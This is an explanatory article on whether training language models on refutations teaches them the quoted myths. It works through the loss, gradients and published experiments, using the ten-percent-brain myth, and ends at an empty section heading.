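# How next-token prediction trains language models on myths quoted inside refutations

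## What a model is trained on when it reads a refutation

A large language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. False claims appear in this collection both in texts that assert them and in refutations, which state a myth, or widely repeated false claim, in order to say that it is false. The sentence "It is a myth that humans use only ten percent of their brains" contains the words "humans use only ten percent of their brains", and training rewards the model for predicting those words along with the rest.

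One argument is that training on a refutation teaches the model the quoted myth. The opposing argument is that the model learns the whole refutation, including the part that marks the claim as false. Both start from the same facts about how training scores a text.

### Tokens, the loss and the causal mask

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). "10%" is often two or more tokens, while "ten" is usually one. For simplicity, the examples below treat every word as one token. This doesn't affect the argument.

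At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If that token is "ten" and the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.5 (with natural logarithms). If the probability was 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9, and if it was 1, the penalty is zero.

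The next-token loss of a text is the sum of these penalties. For a text of *T* tokens,

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where the part after the bar is the prefix, everything in the text before the token in question. The sum follows from the chain rule of probability, as the derivation in *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) shows: the probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its prefix, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Making the loss small is therefore the same as making the documents in the collection probable, myths and refutations included.

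Take the short fact-check "Claim: Humans use only ten percent of their brains. Rating: False." Among the terms in its loss are these:

- −log p("ten" | "Claim: Humans use only")
- −log p("percent" | "Claim: Humans use only ten")
- −log p("False" | "Claim: Humans use only ten percent of their brains. Rating:")

During training, the prefix always comes from the original text, never from the model's own guesses. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) makes this point in comparing training with generation. So even if the model gave "ten" a tiny probability, the prefix contains "ten" when the model predicts "percent", which is then easy to guess. Most of what is specific to this myth is in the token "ten". The other words of the claim would be easy to predict for any model that knows English.

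*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reprints the single line of code that computes the loss in nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. The line compares the model's scores with the next token in the text, for all positions at once. Its inputs are only scores and tokens, with no label for whether a sentence is quoted, asserted or denied. If the trained model treats these cases differently, it can only be because of the surrounding words.

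Without a causal mask, the model could copy each answer from later in the text, because the whole text is in memory and all positions are scored at once. The mask blocks every position from using later ones, so the prediction of "ten" can use "Claim: Humans use only" but nothing after it. The word "False" at the end of the fact-check has no influence on that prediction. "False" has its own term in the loss, with the entire claim in its prefix, and the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) produce both predictions.

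The explanation below applies to the usual kind of language model, which predicts text from left to right. Masked diffusion models, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares with the usual kind, learn to restore randomly masked tokens and can use the words on both sides of the gap. Such a model could use a later "Rating: False" when restoring "ten".

Developers apply this loss at several stages. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest: the model starts from random weights and goes through the full collection. Continued pretraining runs a pretrained model on further text with the same loss, often text from one field. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and the loss can again be the same if those texts are ordinary documents. Companies also use post-training, which covers the methods that turn a next-token predictor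 into something useful for tasks, such as a chat assistant. These stages matter when interpreting experiments, because researchers studying what models learn from refutations can rarely afford to pretrain a large model twice. They more often fine-tune an existing model on documents written for the experiment, and that model has usually already seen the real myths both asserted and refuted.

### One myth in five forms

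The claim that humans use only ten percent of their brains is a convenient example because it is short, false and often refuted. Brain imaging shows activity throughout the brain. In WFAA's *It’s a myth that we only use 10% of our brains*, Eric Chudler, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, told the television station's fact-checkers that every part of the brain does something. Some people trace the figure to the psychologist William James, who wrote that people use only part of their mental resources, but Chudler noted that James never gave a percentage.

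A writer can arrange a correction of the myth in at least five ways. In the table, the myth's words are in bold.

| Form | Example | Prefix when the model predicts "ten" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim then verdict | Claim: **Humans use only ten percent of their brains.** Rating: False. | "Claim: Humans use only" |
| Frame-first | It is a myth that **humans use only ten percent of their brains.** | "It is a myth that humans use only" |
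| Fact-first | People use nearly all of their brains over a day. The old saying that **humans use only ten percent of their brains** is wrong. | The correct account, then "The old saying that humans use only" |
| Negation in the claim's own sentence | **Humans** do not **use only ten percent of their brains.** | "Humans do not use only" |
| Correct account alone | People use nearly all of their brains over a day. | None: the myth does not occur |

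A refutation that gives the claim and then the verdict puts the myth first, so the model has to predict the myth before anything has marked it as false. Without the label "Claim:", the prefix is the same as in a text whose author believes the myth. If the claim also opens the document, no text comes before its first word. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that developers put a special marker at the start of each document so that the model has something from which to predict the first token.

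Fact-checking sites, though, put the label "Claim:" in front of many statements that turn out to be false, so a model trained on enough of their pages could learn to associate the label with falsehood. This would need to be tested.

In the frame-first sentence, the prefix for every word of the myth includes the refuting frame, "It is a myth that". A high probability for "ten" is therefore not a mistake, since anyone who knows the myth, and knows it to be false, would complete the sentence the same way. The fact-first order puts the correct account ("nearly all") in the prefix, which may make "ten percent" less expected until words such as "the old saying" signal a change. How much these orders matter in practice is an empirical question, which the tests of word order address.

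When a refutation negates the myth within the sentence, a single short word marks the claim as false. "Humans do not use only" and "Humans use only" differ by two tokens, and a model that gave those tokens little weight would make nearly the same prediction after either. A text that gives only the correct account contains no myth to predict, so it serves as a comparison that shows what a model learns without repeating the claim.

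### How fact-checks and reference pages word it

Some web pages closely resemble the simplified examples in the table. A record in CIMPLE, a searchable collection of fact-checks, gives little more than the claim "Humans only use 10% of their brains" followed by the rating "not credible", credited to the fact-checking site Snopes. BrainFacts' *Do you only use 10 percent of your brain?* (2010), a page with material from the Society for Neuroscience, turns the claim into a question, answers "FALSE", and then gives the correct account. Although the question doesn't assert the claim, the model is still trained to predict the words "only use 10 percent of your brain" before the verdict.

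Labels in front of the claim are just as common. In Scientific American's *5 Common Myths about the Brain*, each claim appears in capitals after the word "MYTH", and the correction follows the word "FACT". The Association for Psychological Science's teaching page likewise opens its title with "Myth:". Further down, the page also uses the claim as a supposition: if people used only a tenth of the brain, a scan of brain activity should look like a certain slide. The myth's words are inside an "if" clause, so a model has to infer from the surrounding argument that the author rejects the supposition.

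Human readers don't always take in words in the order they appear on the page. A person reads the headline of Full Fact's *Explaining the "we only use 10% of our brains" myth* at a glance as a warning, but the word "myth" comes last. When a model predicts "10%", its prefix is only 'Explaining the "we only use'. The article then begins with the claim in quotation marks, and only the next paragraph adds that the science does not support it. "Myth" is already in the prefix by the time the claim is repeated, unless the program that extracted the text from the web page dropped the headline, in which case the document opens with the myth.

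Longer refutations mix the forms. The WFAA page starts with a frame-first headline, followed by a line from the film *Lucy* in which a professor states the myth as an estimate. Then it gives the question, the answer "This is false", and a sentence with the negation inside it. Later, it quotes Chudler in the fact-first form ("We use all of our brain"), and he then denies the 20% figure, followed by the 10% figure. A model that trains on this page predicts the myth's words repeatedly, each time with more denials in the preceding text.

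In the first paragraph of his 2000 article for Snopes, Benjamin Radford calls the claim an "old myth". He then quotes five versions of it, from a satellite company's advertisement, a television promotion, stage psychics, the seller of an intuition course and Uri Geller, who claims to bend metal with his mind. The quotations are fluent and confident. When Geller's begins, the words "old myth" are several paragraphs back. They are still in the prefix, but the nearest words are Geller's own, which assert the claim without qualification. Any account of what a model learns from refutations has to cover passages like this as well as one-line verdicts.

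At the other extreme, Wikipedia's editors word every entry in their list of common misconceptions as a correction and leave the misconception implied. *A list of common misconceptions* (2011), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, preserves an early wording of the entry on the brain: "People do not use only ten percent of their brains." The current entry differs only in the numeral. The rule keeps the myth from appearing as a sentence of its own, but the words "use only ten percent of their brains" still appear after "not". Other entries don't use the myth's words at all. The one on crime in the United States states that crime fell between 1991 and 2022, and by how much. The same editorial rule therefore produces two of the five forms, which are quite different training exercises for a model.

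### Reproducing a myth and endorsing it

A model reproduces a myth when it gives the myth's words a high probability after some prefix, and endorses the myth when it answers ordinary questions as if the myth were true. Much of the disagreement over refutations is about whether training a model to reproduce a myth also trains it to endorse the myth.

To measure reproduction, a researcher fixes a prefix and a continuation and adds up the log-probabilities of the continuation's tokens. Suppose that after "It is a myth that humans use only" a model gives "ten" a probability of 0.5, "percent" 0.9, "of" 0.95, "their" 0.9 and "brains" 0.95. The whole phrase then has a probability of about 0.37. This figure depends on the phrase's length and wording ("10%" takes some of the probability from "ten percent"), so it is most useful when compared with the figure for the same phrase after another prefix,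 or before and after training. The prefix should be reported with the number, because a probability of 0.37 after "It is a myth that humans use only" shows that the model predicts English well, while the same probability after "Neuroscientists have found that humans use only" would be a reason to worry.

The simplest way to test whether a model endorses a myth is to ask it whether the myth is true. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) gave four chat models 50 popular psychology myths, including the ten-percent claim, and asked for "True" or "False" followed by an explanation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 each answered "True" to 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 to 22% and OpenAI's GPT-4o to 24%. In an earlier survey, junior-level psychology students believed 63% of the myths and senior-level students believed 51%.

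The researchers also asked the models for a short passage explaining why each myth was true, with no mention that it might be false. The request failed for eight myths, so they reworded it until they had passages for those too. Koopman and Zuccon conclude that the models' parameters hold both points of view. The models can reproduce a myth with little or no endorsement of it. The myth's words become probable when the prefix is a request for a supporting passage, but the model mostly rejects the myth when the prefix is a plain statement of it with a demand for "True" or "False".

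The same experiment shows that a test of endorsement can easily end up measuring how closely a model follows its prompt. When the researchers put the supporting passages into the prompt as reference material, the share of myths rated true rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, though it fell to 4% for Llama 4. The models' weights had not changed, so the increases came from the text in the prompt, not from new learning. Even the neutral version of the test puts the myth's own words in the prefix and offers only two answers. An open question such as "How much of the brain does a person use in a day?" avoids both faults. A question about the myth's consequences is a stricter test. Radford points out that if nine tenths of the brain were idle, most head injuries would do little harm, so a model that endorsed the myth should answer wrongly when asked what a stroke does.

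Koopman and Zuccon could not tell why their models endorsed the myths so rarely. The training data may have held more text against the myths than for them, but most companies do not disclose their data, and all four models had also been through post-training. The researchers suggest a controlled follow-up that continues the pretraining of OLMo 2, a fully open model, on texts chosen to support or refute particular myths.

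## The case that the loss teaches the myth

Koopman and Zuccon tested finished models, so their results can't show what any one refutation contributed during training. The argument that refutations teach myths starts from the loss instead. Consider a refutation that opens with "Humans use only ten percent of their brains" and continues "This is false." The model predicts each word only from the words before it, so "This is false" can't change the size of the claim's loss terms or the direction in which they push the model. A believer's post that opens with the same sentence adds the same loss terms, so for those eight words, training on the refutation is the same as training on the myth.

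### The gradient at a single token

At each position, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits, written *z*, into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If *c* is the token that actually comes next, its loss term is

$$\ell = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

As the logit of *c* rises, the first part of this expression changes at a rate of −1 and the second at a rate of *p<sub>c</sub>*. For any other token *k*, only the second part matters. So

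$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = p_c - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq c)$$

These rates of change make up the gradient. Training works by gradient descent, which moves each adjustable number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Since *p<sub>c</sub>* − 1 is negative whenever the model is less than certain, a descent step on this term always raises the logit of the token in the text and lowers all the others. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) derives the same expression and describes it as a force that pulls the model's prediction towards the token it has just been shown.

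Suppose that after "Humans use only" a model gives "ten" a probability of 0.20, "a" 0.30 and "one" 0.10, with the remaining 0.40 spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. The loss on "ten" is −log 0.20, or about 1.61. The gradient is −0.80 on the logit of "ten", +0.30 on that of "a" and +0.10 on that of "one". If a step of size 0.5 acted directly on the logits, the logit of "ten" would rise by 0.40, and its probability would go from 0.20 to about 0.28. Real training adjusts the weights that produce the logits, in much smaller steps, but it also pushes "ten" upward. The calculation is the same whether the next sentence is "This is false" or "Imagine what you could do with the rest."

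The push gets weaker as the model learns the phrase, and at a probability of 0.95 the gradient is only −0.05. Other texts push the other way. Training on a document that begins "Humans use only a fraction of the water they collect" lowers the probability of "ten" after "Humans use only". Over many texts with that prefix, the pushes balance when the model's probability for "ten" equals the share of those texts that continue with "ten".

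Refutations count towards that share. Imagine 100 texts that begin "Humans use only", of which 30 assert the myth, 30 quote it and then refute it, and 40 are about something else. The loss is lowest when the model gives "ten" a probability of 0.60. Without the refutations, the figure would be 30 out of 70, or about 0.43, so in this example the refutations make the model more likely to continue with the myth.

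The calculation is weaker evidence when the refutation is frame-first, meaning that it calls the claim false before stating it. Training on "It is a myth that humans use only ten percent of their brains" raises the probability of "ten" after "It is a myth that humans use only". This would lead the model to state the myth unprompted only if the increase spread to other prefixes.

### How learning spreads between prefixes

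A model has one set of weights for all prefixes, so an update made for one prefix can change its predictions after others. Ren splits the effect of one training step into three factors. If the model trains on text *u* and a researcher then looks at its prediction after another text *o*, the change in the log-probabilities is approximately

$$\Delta \log p(o) \approx -\eta \, A(o) \, K(o,u) \, G(u)$$

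Here η is the step size. *G* is the gradient on the logits from the worked example, which is *p* − 1 for the correct token and *p* for the rest. *K* measures how similar the two texts are for this model by comparing how its weights affect the logits in each case. *A* adjusts the result so the probabilities still add up to one. The formula is a first-order approximation that holds for small steps.

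Ren demonstrates this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. After one large training step on an image of a 4, the network gave "4" a higher probability when shown a 9, which looks similar, and hardly changed its answer for a 0. Applied to text, this suggests that training on "It is a myth that humans use only ten percent" would also raise the probability of "ten" after "Humans use only", since the two prefixes share their last three words. The effect on "ten" as the answer to a question about the brain depends on *K* for that pair of texts, which has to be measured.

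Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured this kind of spread directly in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. With a language model's help, they wrote 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "haggis". They trained models on one text at a time, putting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of training data, then measured how much likelier the keyword had become after prefixes that shared the text's theme but had no logical connection to it. One text described hurricanes as popular gathering places and called vermilion the colour most often associated with joy. After training on it, a model also gave vermilion as a possible colour of sand, human skin and polluted water.

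The effect occurred in three families of models, PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama. In one test, three showings were enough for the pattern to appear in PaLM-2, even when the researchers showed it the text only once every 20 batches. An earlier paper, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), reports a similar case involving a number. After fine-tuning on a false statement that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, a model used "79" for the running speed of mammals and the distance they travelled.

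These results support the claim that words learned after one prefix turn up after others. They support the case about famous myths less well, because the best predictor of spread was how surprising the keyword had been before training. Keywords spread when the model had given them a probability below about 0.001, and spread very little above that level. In the worked example, "ten" starts at 0.20, 200 times the threshold, so a model already trained on a lot of text about the ten-percent myth is unlikely to show this effect. The effect is more likely with a new rumour that the model first sees in a fact-check.

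A refuting frame might even reduce the spread. Sun and colleagues rewrote the texts that spread most, adding intermediate steps before the keyword to make it less surprising. Spread fell by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in the other two model families, and the models still learned the original text. Words such as "an old saying about the brain is that" could likewise make "ten percent" less surprising, though the experiment did not include such refutations.

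In these experiments, the models carried a word into other contexts, but a model that calls polluted water vermilion has not come to believe anything about the colour of joy. In a further test, the researchers discarded the largest 8% of the changes to PaLM-2's weights. The spread fell by a median of 96%, yet the model remained about as good at producing the keyword in its original text. Learning to reproduce a passage is therefore at least partly separable from carrying its words into other contexts. The researchers say they don't know why the spread occurs.

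### Repetition in fixed words

Supporters of the argument can add that myths tend to circulate in nearly fixed words, while refutations vary. Each copy of "use only ten percent of their brains" trains the model to predict the same tokens after nearly the same prefixes, so the small updates add up. The updates from corrections are spread across "This is wrong", "no scientific evidence supports this", "brain scans show otherwise" and many other phrasings. On this view, the model would learn the myth more strongly than any single denial.

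This is plausible for slogans and proverbs, but it can be overstated. The five versions of the brain myth that Radford collected differ in wording, and "10%", "ten percent" and "a tenth" are different tokens. Some refutations also repeat the same wording extremely consistently. A fact-checking site may print "Rating: False" under thousands of unrelated claims, so a model trains on the verdict far more often than on any one myth.

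Experiments on repetition have mostly used false statements that nobody refutes. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on texts about 52 well-established facts. Some texts gave the right answer (for example, that the cheetah is the fastest animal), and others gave a plausible wrong one, such as the tiger. The researchers varied the proportion of false texts and wrote them in several styles, including news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries.

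| Share of texts with the false answer | Rate at which models preferred the false answer |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model |

Repetition clearly matters, and it had an effect here even though the wording varied. When every text was false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. But with equal numbers of true and false texts, the models preferred the false answer in about a third of cases or fewer, presumably because the original pretraining and the true texts both favoured the right one. Most refutations also give the correct account. If a refutation affected a model exactly as a false text and a true text would together, the closest comparison would be the middle row of the table, where the models did not favour the myth.

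### Imitative falsehoods

The worry that accurate prediction of human text could make a model less truthful predates these experiments. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. A model usually gets a multiplication problem wrong because it hasn't learned its training data well enough. But the training objective rewards imitative falsehoods, so a model that predicts its data better should produce more of them.

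To test this, the researchers wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

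Vague answers explain only part of the small models' advantage. The benchmark counts an irrelevant truth or "No comment" as truthful, but the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, in which Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to ready-made true and false answers. The form of the questions doesn't explain the trend either. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

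TruthfulQA selected 437 of its questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which made that model look worse than it otherwise would have. It didn't filter questions this way with GPT-Neo/J, however, and there was a similar trend of larger models being less truthful.

*TruthfulQA* is good evidence that models of that period absorbed misconceptions from their training text, but much weaker evidence that they learned them from refutations. Lin and colleagues attribute the errors to false claims that people often state, and they didn't separate documents that assert a claim from documents that quote it to deny it. A myth can have a high likelihood because believers repeat it, because critics quote it, or both, and a test of the finished model can't show which.

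Later results are mixed and mostly concern related questions. Models released soon after the benchmark, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions, scored better but remained well below the human participant. The chat models in Koopman and Zuccon's test rejected most of the myths. Post-training may partly explain this, but the result shows that a model trained on a web full of myths need not endorse most of them.

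Inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse, has also appeared in other tests. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that the Inverse Scaling Prize, whose findings came out in 2023, found this pattern on tasks involving negation. This is relevant to refutations that deny a myth with a single "not". *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that larger models in the Qwen3 family, tested before any post-training, were no better at resisting misleading examples in a prompt, and on the whole were worse. Because the false material was in the prompt, that experiment measures how strongly models follow their prompt, not whether larger models learned more myths in training.

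### What the calculation leaves open

The *p* − 1 calculation shows that each myth token's own loss term pushes the model to reproduce the myth after a particular prefix. In the earlier example, a model that gives "ten" a probability of 0.60 after "Humans use only" has correctly estimated how often the documents continue with that word. Thirty of the 60 documents that continue with "ten" are refutations, and a model that had learned them perfectly would need to predict the claim before the denial. A model could assign the same probability and still answer "False" whenever someone asked whether the claim was true.

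To show that training leads the model to endorse the myth, a supporter of the argument has to show that the increased probability of "ten" after "Humans use only" carries over to prefixes such as "How much of the brain does a person use in a day?" Shared weights make this possible, but they can also spread the verdict. In "Claim: Humans use only ten percent of their brains. Rating: False", the loss on "False" has its own gradient of *p* − 1, and the resulting update can affect other prefixes too. If someone asks, "Is it true that humans use only ten percent of their brains?", the prompt contains the entire claim and calls for a verdict, so it resembles the text before "False" at least as closely as it resembles the three words before "ten". A supporter therefore needs a reason to expect the myth to spread further than the verdict. The myth's fixed wording is one possible reason, but the regularity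 of fact-checkers' verdicts counts against it.

The claim that the update raises the probability of "ten" whatever follows has a smaller gap. It is true of the step that the "ten" term would produce alone, but in practice the training program adds up the gradients from all the tokens in a text, and usually from several texts, before it changes the weights. In Ren's version of the formula for language models, the change at any one token is a sum of contributions from every token in the training text. A later "False" can't alter the contribution from "ten", but its own contribution could reinforce or partly cancel it. Since the "ten" term directly trains the prediction of "ten" after "Humans use only", its contribution will normally be the largest, and complete cancellation would be surprising.

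### Gradients from the refuting words

The most important technical qualification is that the model can reuse what it computes while reading the myth. At each token, it builds a list of numbers called a hidden state. The model uses the state at "only" to predict "ten". It also keeps that state, and a mechanism called attention lets it draw on earlier states at later positions. When the model predicts "False" at the end of the fact-check, it can use the states at "only", "ten", "percent" and "brains".

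The causal mask keeps information about later words out of these states while the model processes the text, but gradients flow backward from later predictions to earlier states. To reduce the loss on "False", the training program calculates how each earlier state affected the prediction and adjusts the weights that produced it. If "False" would have been easier to predict had the state at "brains" contained more about which claim this was, or about how often such claims are wrong, the update shifts the weights toward producing such a state.

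Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate these two sources of change. They imagine that the model has its own copy of the weights, θ<sub>*i*</sub>, at each position *i*. If ℓ<sub>*j*</sub> is the loss on the prediction made at position *j*, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with *j* = *i* start from *p* − 1 and train each position to make its own prediction. The terms with *j* > *i* train a position to help with later predictions. In a refutation, they let the loss on "False" affect how the model processes "ten percent of their brains". The refutation therefore helps determine how the model represents the myth, although it can't change the myth's own loss terms. These adjustments also affect the state at "only", so they can slightly change the probability of "ten" the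 next time the phrase appears.

This flow is easiest to see when developers leave chosen tokens out of the loss but keep them in the text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that training then shapes a left-out token's hidden state only through that state's usefulness for predicting later tokens. The ordinary loss also trains the model to predict the token itself, so both influences act on the same state at once. The researchers say the ordinary objective entangles the ability to generate a text with the ability to understand it, which fairly describes the difficulty with refutations.

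It is less certain how much the backward flow matters in practice. Wu and colleagues trained one small GPT-2 model in the normal way and another with the *j* > *i* terms removed. The average loss per token was 3.28 for the normal model and 3.40 for the other. A model that couldn't use earlier hidden states at all had a loss of 5.33. States trained only to predict the next token therefore already contained most of what later predictions needed. In the fact-check, a state that helps to predict "brains" after "ten percent of their" may already contain enough about the claim for the model to predict "False", so training on the verdict may not need to change that state much.

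The flow can be decisive when a task requires it. In an artificial task where the answer depended on calculations best done several positions earlier, normal training almost eliminated the error, while training without the later gradients did only a little better than always answering zero. With ordinary text, the flow became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion weights. Current models are far larger. The training texts in both language experiments were only 64 tokens long, which is enough for a one-line fact-check but not for an article like Radford's, where the words that mark a quotation as a myth may be several paragraphs away.

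## The case that the model learns the refutation as a whole

The opposing argument concerns the combined effect of all the training updates, while the gradient at one token gives the direction of only one. Training lowers the loss over a whole collection of text, and the model with the lowest possible loss gives a myth a high probability only after prefixes that writers tend to follow with that myth.

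To see why, take every text in the collection that contains a certain prefix. Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the share of them that continue with token *k*, and *q<sub>k</sub>* the probability the model gives that token. The average loss at that point is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k + \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which the model can't change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the shares. So each prefix has its own target, and the best probability for "ten" after "It is a myth that humans use only" doesn't affect the best probability after "Neuroscientists have found that humans use only". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes pretraining as density estimation, where the optimal model matches the distribution of its training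 text.

This also applies to whole texts. In the earlier example of 100 texts that begin "Humans use only", the refutations raised the best probability for "ten" from 0.43 to 0.60. But a model that matched the collection would deny the claim in half of the texts where it wrote "ten", so it would assert the myth without a denial in 30 texts out of 100, compared with 30 out of 70 if the refutations were missing.

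To predict text accurately, a model has to use whatever the preceding text reveals about who is writing and why. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the person likely to have written the context, and that these inferences can influence the text it generates. A fact-checker and a believer may both write "ten percent of their brains", but the words around the phrase differ.

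### What a refuting frame is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly training rewards a model for using a refuting frame, such as "It is a myth that", to predict whether the myth comes next. Suppose 1,000 passages reach a point where the myth could come next. In 300 of them, a refuting frame comes first, and 95% of these continue with the myth. The other 700 have no such frame, and 10% of these continue with the myth. For simplicity, the choice between the myth and anything else counts as a single prediction.

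A model that uses the frame predicts 0.95 after it and 0.10 elsewhere. A model that ignores the frame does best by predicting the overall rate of 0.355 (355 out of 1,000) everywhere. The table gives each model's average loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Passages | Number that continue with the myth | Loss if the model uses the frame | Loss if it ignores the frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
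| 300 refutations | 285 | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| 700 plain passages | 70 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| All 1,000 | 355 | 0.29 | 0.65 |

The gap of about 0.36 nats per passage is the reward for learning the frame. Some of it comes from the plain passages, where the model that ignores the frame predicts the myth more than three times too often. Training therefore rewards a model both for expecting the myth after the frame and for not expecting it elsewhere. (If the myth came before the frame, the frame could not help the model predict it.)

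But training rewards the model for linking a phrase to what follows it, and the model can do that without treating the claim as false. If the 300 passages began "As everyone knows," and the percentages were the same, the gap would still be 0.36 nats. The two openings differ in the text that comes after the claim. A writer who begins with "It is a myth that" usually goes on to give the correct account or the evidence against the claim, and a model has to learn something about what "myth" implies to predict those words well.

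The model with the lowest loss is not necessarily truthful. It still continues 10% of the plain passages with the myth, as their writers did. Lin and colleagues call such continuations imitative falsehoods. If the argument is right, refutations don't teach the model the myth, but texts by people who believe it still do.

### Without the plain passages

If we train only on the 300 refutations, without the 700 plain passages, the model that uses the frame and the model that ignores it both predict the myth at 0.95, which is now the overall rate. Both have a loss of 0.20, so the gap is zero. Only the model that ignores the frame would also predict the myth at 0.95 in a plain passage, but nothing in this training set rewards predicting the myth only in refutations.

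The trained model's predictions then depend on its starting weights and on how training divides the update among them. A very simple model could compute the log-odds of the myth, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by adding an adjustable number *b*, which applies to every passage, to another, *w*, which applies only when the frame is present. Before training, *b* is −2.20 and *w* is zero, so the model gives the myth a probability of 0.10 with or without the frame.

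Every training passage contains the frame, so *b* and *w* receive identical gradients and rise together. When the myth's probability after the frame reaches 0.95, the log-odds there have risen from −2.20 to 2.94, and *b* and *w* have each contributed half of that increase. By then *b* is about 0.37, so the model gives the myth a probability of 0.59 in passages without the frame, almost six times its starting value.

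A real network has no such pair of numbers. How much an update affects its predictions in plain passages depends on how similar the two kinds of prefix are with respect to its weights, which *K* measures in Ren's formula. The example shows only that a model can drop the frame without increasing its training loss.

Adding just 30 plain passages to the 300 refutations is enough to change this. If three of the 30 continue with the myth, the gap returns to about 0.17 nats per passage. The plain passages push *b* down, *w* rises to compensate, and the best solution again gives the myth a probability of 0.95 after the frame and 0.10 elsewhere.

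The conditional-distribution argument is therefore strongest for pretraining on a famous myth, such as the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, because the web has many passages about the brain that don't mention it. The argument is weaker for a new rumour that appears only in fact-checks, and for fine-tuning on only refutations. In both cases, the model may already have learned from other topics that "It is a myth that" marks a claim as false. That knowledge could keep it from repeating the new claim without the refutation, but the argument from the lowest loss can't show whether it does.

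### Whether the loss favours the truth by itself

Many false statements appear without any surrounding text that marks them as false. A more ambitious version of the argument would be that training favours true statements even then, because they are consistent with one another and errors are not. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would assign half the probability to the correct solution.

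When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct answer 59.0% of the probability, measured against every error the generator could have made. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the figure was 48.8%, or 49.3% for answers of equal length. Models up to about 3 billion parameters gave similar results. One single-rule error of a different design did lose some probability to the correct answer, and Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurements.

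A myth is much more like the consistent rule than the random errors, since its believers all make the same mistake. On this evidence, a model with no other cues will roughly match how often each version appears. Krestnikov also found that the model preferred the false answer in 72% of the pairs he compared when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. This supports the claim that models approach the distribution of their training text, but it also means that a model needs some cue in the text to tell myths from facts.

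### Truth as a hidden variable

The surrounding statements could provide such a cue. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a writer has just called the moon landing a hoax, a claim that the Earth is flat becomes more likely. A model can therefore lower its loss by inferring whether the text so far is true, even though no label in the text says "true" or "false".

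Ravfogel and colleagues used about 71,000 labelled mentions of events in 2,913 articles as evidence that falsehoods cluster. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators for *MAVEN-Fact* to label each event from the text alone. An event counts as certainly false when the text presents it as not having happened. If a sentence correctly reported that a city did not surrender, the surrender would therefore be labelled "false". A myth would be labelled "true" if an article stated it confidently. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, but not whether sincere falsehoods do.

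### The toy transformer

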